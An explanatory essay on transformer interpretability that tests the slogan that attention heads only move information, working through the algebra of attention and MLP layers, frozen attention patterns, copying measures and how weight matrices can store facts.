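# Does attention only move information? What is true by definition and what must be tested

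## The claim and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity, often say that a transformer's attention layers move information from one place in the text to another and that its other layers, called MLP layers, compute with that information. People mean different things by this description. Some readings are true of any transformer, but others could turn out to be false of every transformer trained so far, and it takes a little algebra to tell them apart.

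### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer calculates something from the current vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the predicted probabilities.

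Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and GPT-3 has 96 such pairs. If $x_i^{0}$ is the starting vector at position $i$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are what the attention layer and the MLP layer of pair $\ell$ add there, then after $L$ pairs the stream holds

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The stream is therefore a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. The formulas here leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. Most of that step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and interpretability papers usually drop it from the notation.

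### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. Most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads per layer. At position $i$, a head can use that position and earlier ones, but not later ones, because those hold the tokens the model is supposed to predict. The head's computation at position $i$ has four steps.

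1. Scores. For each visible position $j$ the head calculates

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a shorter vector called the query, and $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a vector called the key. Both have length $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128. Their dot product is large when they point in similar directions, and dividing it by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range.

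2. Softmax. The head converts the scores into weights,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

which are all positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full table of these weights, for all pairs of positions, is the attention pattern $A$. To say that a head "attends to" position $j$ from position $i$ means only that $A_{ij}$ is large.

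3. Weighted sum. A third matrix, $W_V$, turns the vector at each visible position into a value vector, again of length $d_{\text{head}}$, and the head averages these using the weights:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j.$$

4. Output map. A last matrix, $W_O$, stretches the average back to the full length of the stream, and the model adds the result, $h_i = W_O r_i$, at position $i$.

The four matrices are the head's learned weights and stay the same for every text, while the scores and the attention pattern change with the text. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which describes what information the head "reads and writes" (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2025).

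*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses an invented example to show how this arrangement is useful. After the words "A scared, winged creature", the model has to predict what comes next, probably a verb. A head whose queries match the keys of adjectives would give high weights to "scared" and "winged" and add compressed versions of their vectors to the stream at "creature". Later layers could then favour "fly" or "dart" over "debate".

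### One MLP layer

The letters stand for multi-layer perceptron, an old name for a simple feed-forward network. At position $i$ the layer adds

$$m_i = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $x_i$ now includes whatever the attention layer just before has contributed. The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream vector to a longer one, typically four times as long, whose entries are the layer's neurons. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each neuron separately. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone; many later models use GeLU, a smoothed relative. $W_2$ maps the outcome back to the length of the stream, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed vectors of learned offsets. Because of $\sigma$, a neuron can stay silent until a combination of inputs passes a threshold, something no matrix can do alone.

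Newer designs vary both formulas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists grouped-query attention in Llama 3, multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V3, and MLP layers with extra gates or many alternative "experts". In these variants, the attention formula still mixes positions and the MLP formula does not, which is the feature that matters most here.

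The head's formula sums over other positions $j$, while the MLP layer's formula has no such sum and instead applies the function $\sigma$. The head also has a nonlinear function, the softmax in step 2, which it applies after multiplying one position's vector by another's. The sum and $\sigma$ suggest a division of labour in which the head moves information and the MLP layer processes it, and much of the disagreement about the claim is over how to classify the head's multiplication and softmax.

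### How researchers word the claim

The standard source for the claim is a sentence in Elhage and colleagues' paper: "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." They explain that a head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another. The sentence introduces a way of rewriting the head's equation that separates the choice of source positions from what the head does with the information there. It does not contain the word "only", and Elhage and colleagues were not reporting a comparison between attention and MLP layers. Such a comparison would have been difficult, since most of the paper concerns toy models of at most two layers, from which they had removed the MLP layers because they had made little progress in understanding them. Later in the paper, they liken two-layer models, in which some heads build on the output of others, to a computer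 program running an algorithm.

Later restatements pair the remark about attention with a contrasting one about MLP layers. According to Barez and colleagues, attention modules "primarily route, aggregate, and compose information across token positions", whereas MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. Beckmann and Queloz write that heads identify relevant information and carry it across residual streams, while MLP layers "perform computations" within a single stream. They qualify this contrast in footnotes. They concede that the dot product and the softmax make attention nonlinear and allow a form of selectivity, as activation functions do in MLP layers. They also concede that a head transforms what it carries, through $W_V$ and $W_O$, and so can combine and recall information in place. They still regard MLP layers as the main site of such work because these have larger matrices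 and hold more than two thirds of a model's parameters.

That is a reasonable basis for a rule of thumb but weak support for a conclusion. A parameter count measures how much a layer can store, and the amount of computation the layer does may not be proportional to it. The word "primarily" is also a weak point because it makes the claim about amounts, and neither text proposes a unit for measuring how much of a head's activity is routing and how much is something else.

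*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is more guarded. It describes MLP layers as processing information within a position, and says attention layers "conditionally move and process information between context positions". Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Joshua Batson, who co-wrote this one, both work at Anthropic, so the change in wording is not a dispute between rival groups.

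Olah is an author of both. In the newer wording, the two kinds of layer differ in where they process information, without the earlier assumption that only one of them does.

### Four kinds of statement

The claim that attention moves information and MLP layers compute may be any of four kinds of statement, and each needs different support.

An architectural claim is true of every transformer of a given design, whatever its weights. For example, attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that carries information from one position to another. The formulas establish this, since normalisation and MLP layers act on each position separately. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing the flow of data through applications built on language models, relies on this fact. Without the attention layers, the prediction at each position could depend only on the token there and its place in the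 text. Such a model could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but very little about longer passages. The claim does not hold for some hybrid models, which replace part of their attention with state-space layers that also carry information across positions. Even in a standard transformer, the fact that only attention moves information between positions does not imply that attention does nothing else.

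A verbal claim is one whose truth depends on the meaning chosen for a word. An example is the claim that taking a weighted average of vectors is moving them, not computing with them. Two researchers can agree on every number inside a model and still disagree about this claim, because one counts addition as computation and the other does not. No experiment will settle their disagreement, though one meaning may prove more useful than the other.

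An expressivity claim concerns what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. For example, *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that attention heads can implement an MLP layer if its activation function belongs to a restricted class, which includes SiLU and close approximations of ReLU and GeLU. One head with an internal dimension of 1 and a slightly unusual mask reproduces one neuron, so an MLP layer with $\ell$ neurons becomes a sum of $\ell$ heads. A model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each has a 768-dimensional residual stream and, at the usual ratio of four neurons per dimension, 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. The conversion would therefore add 3,072 heads to a layer that had 12. The proof gives no reason to think that training ever produces heads like these.

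An empirical claim is about what trained models do, and it could have turned out false. One example is the claim that most heads in a certain small model copy tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were "significantly copying", meaning that attending to a token raised the predicted probability of that token. They judged this from the eigenvalues of the matrix formed by combining each head's OV circuit with the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, whereas random weights would give equal numbers of positive and negative ones, so the result was not guaranteed. They warned that the statistic is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some tokens when the head attends to them.

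Other empirical findings fit the slogan less easily. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes the width of the current line of text, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before. The same head also links the two halves of split years such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. They remark that a head's behaviour across a broad range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, so findings from a few heads should be generalised with caution, whether they support the slogan or contradict it.

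Support for one kind of statement can be mistaken for support for another. The architectural fact is beyond dispute, but it is a mistake to treat the empirical claim that trained heads only move information as equally certain. The opposite mistake is to cite the expressivity theorem as evidence that real heads behave like neurons.

The difference matters in practice because researchers' beliefs about attention affect which parts of a model they study. *Circuit Tracing*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, replaced a language model's MLP layers with components that are easier to interpret and used the result to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which internal features influenced which others on a given prompt. It left attention in place and used frozen patterns, recorded from the model's own run and held constant, which kept the influences linear and easy to trace. The graphs could then show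 that information had moved from one token to another, but not why the heads had attended there. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, the graph linked the token "B" to the answer "B" without explaining why the model had not picked A or C. Kamath and colleagues report that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts, because the missing part was "the crux of the computation".

The Anthropic researchers made the omission deliberately, as a simplification, and pointed it out before they began to repair it. A researcher who took the slogan for an established finding would have drawn the same incomplete graphs and had no reason to revisit them. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that address the same gap by giving attention its own interpretable nodes.

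## What the equations guarantee for any weights

A head calculates its attention pattern, then uses the pattern to build an output. Elhage and colleagues rewrote the second step in a form that makes it fairly easy to see what holds for every head, whatever its weights.

### The factored form

Suppose the head has already calculated its pattern $A$. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j.$$

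Each $A_{ij}$ is a single number, so the matrix $W_O$ can move inside the sum and past it:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The two matrices of the OV circuit combine into a single matrix, $W_{OV}$. The head multiplies every source vector by this same matrix, and only the attention weight that scales the result depends on the pair of positions.

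The residual stream vectors for all positions can be stacked in a table $x$ with one row per position. The head replaces each row with a weighted average of rows, using the weights in $A$, and applies $W_{OV}$ to each row separately. The averaging combines entries within each column, while $W_{OV}$ combines entries within each row. Both operations are linear, so they can be done in either order.

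The tensor product sign $\otimes$ is a notation for such pairs of operations. The expression $(P \otimes Q)\,x$ means that $P$ mixes the rows of $x$ while $Q$ acts on each row, and $\text{Id}$ marks a side on which nothing happens. In this notation the value map, the averaging and the output map, read from right to left, give

$$h(x) = (\text{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \text{Id})\,(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\;x.$$

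Tensor products multiply side by side, by the rule $(P \otimes Q)(R \otimes S) = PR \otimes QS$. On the left of the signs only $A$ survives, and on the right $W_O$ and $W_V$ combine:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV})\;x.$$

In words, $A$ mixes positions and $W_{OV}$ acts on each vector.

This is a very restricted kind of map. Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 2,048 positions and 768 dimensions, so the table has about 1.6 million entries, and an arbitrary linear map from one such table to another would need about 2.5 trillion coefficients. The factored form has about 4.2 million numbers in $A$, nearly half of them zero because a head cannot look ahead, and 590,000 in $W_{OV}$. (Nobody runs a model this way, since multiplying by $W_V$ and then $W_O$ is much cheaper than multiplying by their product.)

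Elhage and colleagues conclude that the choice of which tokens to move information from is "completely separable" from what the head reads and how it writes it. This is true of the weights, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in $A$, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only in $W_{OV}$. However, the head calculates $A$ from the same table $x$ that it then multiplies, which the notation doesn't show. A fuller version would be $h(x) = (A(x) \otimes W_{OV})\,x$, in which $x$ appears twice.

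### Running the model twice

To justify treating the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a model with attention layers but no MLP layers runs twice on the same text. In the second run, each head reuses its attention pattern from the first run instead of calculating a new one. The second run's logits, the model's scores for each possible next token, are then a linear function of the tokens.

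For a model with one layer, the function is short enough to write out. Let $t$ be the text as a table in which each row is all zeros except for a single one marking the token at that position. Let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the matrix that turns vectors into logits. Then

$$\text{logits} = \Big(\text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\Big)\;t.$$

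The first term is the direct path from each token to the prediction at its own position, and each head adds one more term. If the patterns $A^h$ are held fixed, everything in the large brackets is constant. Deeper models have more terms, some of which multiply the matrices of several heads together, but each is still a constant applied to $t$.

Because the second run is linear, replacing the fifth word of the text during that run changes the logits by an amount that depends only on the old word, the new word and the recorded patterns. A model that always worked this way could only add the separate effects of "bank" and "river", so a nearby "river" could not change the effect of "bank".

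This holds only if the model has no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues note that the activation function prevents the same step in an MLP layer, although a layer with ReLU neurons becomes linear if one also fixes which neurons are active. In an ordinary transformer, the equations guarantee linearity only for each head separately, where the output is linear in the stream vectors the head reads once its pattern is constant.

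The frozen model is guaranteed to match the real one only on the text that supplied the patterns. A very small head shows how the two can differ on other text. Suppose the stream vectors have a single entry each, 1 at position 1 and 2 at position 2. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_{OV}$ all equal 1, so the score is the product of the two entries. At position 2, the score for position 1 is $2 \times 1 = 2$ and the score for position 2 is $2 \times 2 = 4$. Softmax gives weights of 0.119 and 0.881, and the output is $0.119 \times 1 + 0.881 \times 2 = 1.881$.

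If the head were linear, doubling both inputs would double its output to 3.762. This is what happens when the attention pattern is frozen. When the pattern is recalculated, the scores become 8 and 16, nearly all the weight goes to position 2, and the output is 3.999. The whole head is therefore not a linear function of its input.

| Inputs | Output with the first pattern frozen | Output with the pattern recalculated |
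|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| 2, 4 | 3.762 | 3.999 |
| 3, 2 | 2.119 | 2.881 |

In the last row, only the first input changes, from 1 to 3. This is closer to what happens in practice, because layer normalisation would cancel a uniform doubling before it reached the head. The real head now draws mainly on position 1, whereas the frozen head still gives that position a weight of 0.119.

The frozen head is not generally a good approximation of the real one, even for small changes in the input. If both of the original inputs grow by one per cent, the frozen output rises by 0.019 and the real output by 0.023. The difference comes from the change in the pattern, which contributes even when the change in the input is tiny.

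### Six properties of every standard head

For the standard design, the following hold whatever the weights are.

- Only attention layers carry anything between positions, because every other formula uses the vector at one position alone.
- A head is linear in its input once its pattern is constant, because $A \otimes W_{OV}$ is then a table of constants.
- A head's output is a weighted average of transformed source vectors, because softmax weights are positive and add up to one.
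- One weight scales everything a head carries from position $j$ to position $i$, because $A_{ij}$ is a single number that multiplies a whole vector.
- The rank of $W_{OV}$ is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, because everything passes through a value vector of that length.
- The heads in a layer add, because the layer's output matrix splits into one block per head.

By the third property, if all the visible vectors are identical, the head's output is $W_{OV}$ times that vector, regardless of how many copies there are or what the QK circuit contains. A head also cannot attend to nothing, because its weights must add up to one. Elhage and colleagues found that trained heads sometimes compensate by putting most of their weight on a default token whose value vector is small, so the head's output is small too.

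The fourth property limits how selective a head can be. Suppose a head copies both the gender and the number of a noun. It can copy more from one noun than from another, but it cannot copy mostly gender from the first and mostly number from the second, because $W_{OV}$ fixes the mixture. Likewise, two positions that give the same weight to the same source receive the same vector from it.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives a short proof that the product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than the dimension they share. If the stream has 768 dimensions and the head has 64, a source vector can vary in at least 704 independent directions without changing what the head carries from it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) concludes that each head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the stream.

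The equations don't determine which subspace that is. The same paper compared heads that attend to the previous token and found a weak tendency for them to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. That is an empirical finding about one trained model, whereas the limit of 64 dimensions would hold even with random weights.

The sixth property is easy to miss because of the way people usually write the layer. The original transformer paper stacks the heads' averages into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. If one cuts that matrix into blocks, the product becomes a sum:

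$$\left[\,W_O^{1}\;\; W_O^{2}\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^1 + W_O^{2} r^2.$$

No head's output can depend on the output of another head in the same layer. Their outputs can only reinforce or cancel each other when the layer adds them up.

### "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay"

In their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that the separation of $A$ from $W_{OV}$ has a drawback. They describe a head's behaviour in such a model by skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens. The current token, such as "in", attends to an earlier source token, such as "keep", and this makes a third token, such as "mind", more likely to come next. Any number of other tokens may separate the source from the current token.

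If $a$ is the source, $b$ the current token and $c$ the possible next token, the head's effect has roughly the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\; f_2(a,c).$$

The first factor is the weight that $b$ gives to $a$, which comes from the QK circuit. The second is what attending to $a$ does to the logit of $c$, which comes from the OV circuit. No factor contains both $b$ and $c$. ("Roughly" because the weight also depends on the other visible tokens, which compete for a share of it.)

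If a head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending to "keep", it also supports "keep … in bay". Suppose "in" attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.6, "at" attends to it with a weight of 0.4, and full attention to "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 5 each. The head then raises both logits by 3 after "in" and by 2 after "at". To stop it from raising "bay" after "in", either the attention weight from "in" to "keep" or the effect of "keep" on "bay" would have to be zero. The first change would also remove the head's support for "keep … in mind", and the second would remove its support for "keep … at bay".

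Elhage and colleagues call this a bug, although they think it is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall. They often saw such errors in the expanded weights but did not measure how much the errors reduced predictive accuracy. The limitation itself follows from the factored form, so it does not need to be measured. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) attributes it to the OV circuit, which does not depend on which token is attending.

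The limit applies to one head, not to a whole layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* describes a toy model with two heads, trained on many skip-trigrams that all began with the same token and had different endings. The two heads learned them with zero loss, which one head could not have done. If the same method is applied to the "keep" example, the first head attends from the current token to itself and raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", whether or not "keep" has appeared. The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output.

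The layer carries out an if-then rule by adding the two outputs, which cancel unless "keep" came earlier. In practice, the division between the trained heads was less neat, and each handled some of the skip-trigrams.

Suppose we record this small model's attention patterns on a text that contains "keep", freeze them, and then replace "keep" with an unrelated word. The second head still attends to the position where "keep" used to be, so it no longer produces the negative that should cancel the first head's output, and the model still predicts "mind". The "if" in the rule depended on calculating where the second head attends, and freezing removes that calculation.

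### Normalisation, biases, positions and gates

The algebra so far omits several details of real models. Most of them weaken the six properties only slightly, but one recent design change weakens them considerably.

Elhage and colleagues show that all of layer normalisation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights except the division of each vector by a measure of its spread. This division is not linear, because the divisor depends on the vector. But it only multiplies the whole vector by one number, which is computed from a single position. A careful version of the two-run experiment would therefore record these numbers along with the patterns and hold both constant. Otherwise, a head in a real model is not quite linear in the residual stream, even with a frozen pattern.

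Some models add constants, called biases, to the queries, keys and values. Biases on the queries and keys affect only the pattern. A bias $b_V$ on the values adds the same vector $W_O b_V$ to the output at every position, because the weights that multiply it add up to one. The head is then linear plus a constant, so doubling its input no longer exactly doubles its output. The standard remedy gives every stream vector an extra entry that always equals one and stores the biases as weights on that entry.

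Many models encode word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) points out that this changes the scores but not the value pathway. The pattern still mixes positions and a single matrix still acts on each vector, so the factored form still holds. The QK circuit does change, because the scores now contain information about position that is not in the residual stream, as Kamath and colleagues note.

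The *RoVE* design also rotates the values, then undoes the rotation at the receiving position. The map from $j$ to $i$ becomes $A_{ij}\,W_O R_{j-i} W_V$, where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance. The factored form fails because different pairs of positions no longer share one $W_{OV}$, but the head is still linear when its pattern is constant. García-Castellanos and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with this design and found that they did better than ordinary rotary models, especially on long texts. They also report that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation for a different reason. Its keys and values share compressed storage, which adds positional information to the values, and the reverse rotation corrects for that.

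Gates do more damage. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same observation as Elhage and colleagues, that the value and output matrices merge into one low-rank linear map, but treats it as a weakness to repair. The most effective of the repairs it tests multiplies each entry of the head's average by a number between 0 and 1:

$$h(x)_i = W_O\Big(g(x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j\Big).$$

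Here $g(x_i)$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which a sigmoid function calculates from the vector at the receiving position, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The gate is applied between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the two matrices no longer combine into one. Because the gate depends on $x_i$, the head is not linear even when the attention pattern is constant. Gates that added a nonlinearity at this point consistently improved the models' performance.

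A gated head could also avoid the bug described above. The gate can pass the "mind" part of what came from "keep" when the current token is "in", and the "bay" part when it is "at". The formula allows this, but that isn't evidence that trained gates do it.

Designs of this kind are in use. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes a sigmoid gate on every entry of the attention output just before the final matrix. *GatedV* (2026) lists several other ways to make the value pathway nonlinear. Among these, Neural Attention replaces the linear maps that produce queries, keys and values with small two-layer networks, and LASER takes exponentials of the values before averaging them and a logarithm afterwards. Fixed-pattern linearity is therefore a property of the standard transformer architecture, and anyone who relies on it for a new model should first check that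 model's design.

### "Only attention moves" and "attention only moves"

The first of the six properties, that only attention moves information between positions, holds in all these designs. It does not imply the slogan that attention only moves information, because attention could also do other things.

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* describes a way to replace a transformer's MLP neurons with attention heads. In the converted model, only attention moves information between positions, as in the original, though this is now trivial because no MLP layers remain. But the heads also do everything that the MLP layers did. So the fact that information moves between positions only through attention is not a reason to think that attention does nothing else.

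A head is linear only while its attention pattern is held constant, and in an ordinary run the pattern changes with the inputs. When the first input in the small example went from 1 to 3, the head changed its main source, which no linear function of the inputs could have done. Linearity therefore doesn't support the slogan by showing that a head can only pass along and add up what is already there. Someone might reply that choosing a source is part of moving information. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "moving", but it needs a separate defence because it doesn't follow from the equations.

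Some heads also move little or nothing between positions. At the first position of any text, a head can attend only to that position, so its output there is $W_{OV}x_1$, a transformed copy of what was already there. The first head in the "keep" example attends to its own position throughout. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of something similar in trained models, where some heads attend mainly to the current token and have a $W_{OV}$ with large negative eigenvalues. They suggest that these heads may be erasing what earlier layers wrote, to free space in the residual stream. A head that does this carries nothing from one token to another, so it moves information only if "moving" is defined quite broadly.

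## What "moving information" can mean, and what heads do to what they carry

Suppose "France" appears early in a text, and a head at a later position gives that word nearly all its attention weight. The head then adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector depends on the one at "France". Most researchers would call this moving information, but the phrase has at least four meanings, and the claim that attention only moves information is true under only some of them.

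| Sense | What a head does with $x_j$, the vector at position $j$ | Is this all that attention does? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Makes the output at another position depend on $x_j$ | No, by architecture |
| Copying | Delivers $x_j$ unchanged | No, by architecture; open for the part of $x_j$ that the head reads |
| Re-encoding | Delivers $W x_j$, where the matrix $W$ is the same for every text | Yes, by architecture, once the attention pattern is given |
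| Selecting | Delivers one of the items already in the text and leaves the rest | No, by architecture, if taken exactly; open as an approximation |

Every head that carries something to a later position also does something in place, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. If a head carries anything from position $j$, then $W_{OV}x_j$ is not zero, so the head also adds some of $W_{OV}x_j$ at position $j$ itself. The amount could be negligible, and how much trained heads add in place is an empirical question.

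No head can copy the whole vector, because $W_{OV}$ has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so most of the stream's dimensions are lost. A head could still copy the part it reads. In practice, tests for copying check only whether attending to a token raises that token's score.

The factored form guarantees re-encoding for a standard head. This is the safest reading of the claim, but it also holds for a head with random weights, so it can't be a discovery about trained models.

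A head that can attend to two or more positions always outputs a blend instead of selecting one, though one weight can be so close to 1 that the difference hardly matters. Even then, the head selects among the re-encoded vectors $W_{OV}x_j$. If later layers use the vector for "France" as "Paris", the head has output an item that was not in the text. Both open questions in the table therefore depend largely on what the $W_{OV}$ matrices of trained heads do.

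### Testing whether heads copy

Elhage and colleagues based their count of 10 copying heads out of 12 on the eigenvalues of the matrix that leads from tokens to logits through a head's OV circuit:

$$M = W_U W_{OV} W_E.$$

The entry of $M$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is how much full attention to token $s$ raises the logit of token $t$. A perfect copying head would have large positive numbers on the diagonal and little elsewhere. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers wanted a single number to summarise it.

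An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted set of tokens that $M$ returns unchanged except for multiplication by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is positive, the tokens in the set tend to raise one another's logits. Plural words might raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular ones, for instance. A common summary is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and should be near 0 for a random matrix. Researchers still use it: *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports this ratio for the two heads of a one-layer model and uses the eigenvalues to label one of them a copying head.

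A matrix for a vocabulary of two tokens shows how the measure can mislead:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible. But the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1, which can happen because the eigenvectors, $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, are far from perpendicular. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal, here 4, so the positive eigenvalues establish that tokens raise their own logits on average.

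Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal and measured how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures all indicated that the heads were copying, but they did not regard any of them as a fully robust definition, partly because the notion of copying is vague. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the words themselves. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

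All these measures use only the weights, not the head's activity on actual text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a more direct test, on texts in which a name occurs twice and some heads write towards the repeated name. These heads might be copying the name or only responding to the repetition. The experiment replaces the value vector at the first mention with one for a different name, changing nothing else. If the heads only responded to repetition, their contribution would stay the same, whereas a copying head's output would follow the substituted name. The paper treats this intervention as its direct causal evidence that the heads copy. It also warns that a head's output can look like copying when decoded into tokens even if the decoded part is not what affects the model's behaviour.

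### How a matrix can store facts

A fixed linear map may sound like something that can only rotate or rescale a vector, but it can also hold a list of facts. Let $e_F$ and $e_E$ be the vectors for "France" and "Egypt" as a head receives them, and let $u_P$ and $u_C$ be the vectors that later layers read as "Paris" and "Cairo". Consider the matrix

$$W = u_P\, e_F^{\top} + u_C\, e_E^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a column multiplied by a row. Applied to a vector $x$, the first term measures how far $x$ points along $e_F$ and returns that amount of $u_P$. Suppose that all four vectors have length 1, and that the two country vectors are nearly orthogonal, with a dot product of 0.1. Then

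$$W e_F = u_P\,(e_F\cdot e_F) + u_C\,(e_E\cdot e_F) = u_P + 0.1\,u_C.$$

If $u_P$ and $u_C$ also have a dot product of 0.1, the result scores $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$ for Paris and $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$ for Cairo. With "Egypt" as the input, the two scores swap. The matrix works as a lookup table with two entries, and we can add another fact by adding another outer product.

Exactly orthogonal vectors would remove the interference, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them. It has room for many more that are nearly orthogonal. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random unit vectors, a $d \times d$ matrix can store a number of associations roughly proportional to its number of entries, $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the matrix's rank is limited to $m$, the number is roughly proportional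 to $md$. For a head of 64 dimensions in a stream of 768, $md$ is 49,152. The theorem gives only the rate of growth, so this is not a count of facts, but it suggests that even a narrow head can store many associations. When they trained such matrices, the capacity grew at the predicted rate.

The theorem assumes that no two inputs share an answer. This is true of countries and their capitals, but not of countries and their official languages. Without this assumption, the capacity may be as low as $d$.

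Most questions of fact also involve a relation, since "France" alone does not determine whether the answer should be a capital or a president. Nichani and colleagues show how a single attention layer without an MLP layer can answer such questions. In their task, a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the answer. One head attends to the subject and writes every answer associated with it, so "France" gives a mixture of Paris and the French president. Another attends to the relation and writes every answer of that type, so "capital" gives a mixture of Paris, Cairo and all the other capitals. If each head adds one unit to the score of every answer it writes, Paris ends up with two and every other candidate with one. The layer adds the two sets of answers without multiplying the subject by the relation, and choosing the highest score selects the answer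 that is in both.

This construction is an expressivity claim. A matrix that works this way is usually called a linear associative memory, and papers such as *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) study how training fills such memories in small attention models. Whether the heads of large language models contain anything similar is a separate question.

### Heads that deliver something else

The widest search for such heads is by Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They drew up lists of token pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, adjective to comparative and word to antonym, and scored each head from its weights alone. If $D_R$ is the list of pairs for a relation $R$, the score is

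$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest entries in column } s \text{ of } M\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of pairs for which the head, given the source token, strongly promotes the target. For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. For every model except Llama-3.1 70B, the token vectors first went through the model's first MLP layer, because its output is closer to what later heads receive.

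A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. This is a low threshold, equal to about 7 of the 45 capitals on the Llama list. But in the same analysis with random matrices of matching mean and spread, none reached it for any relation in five of the six models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

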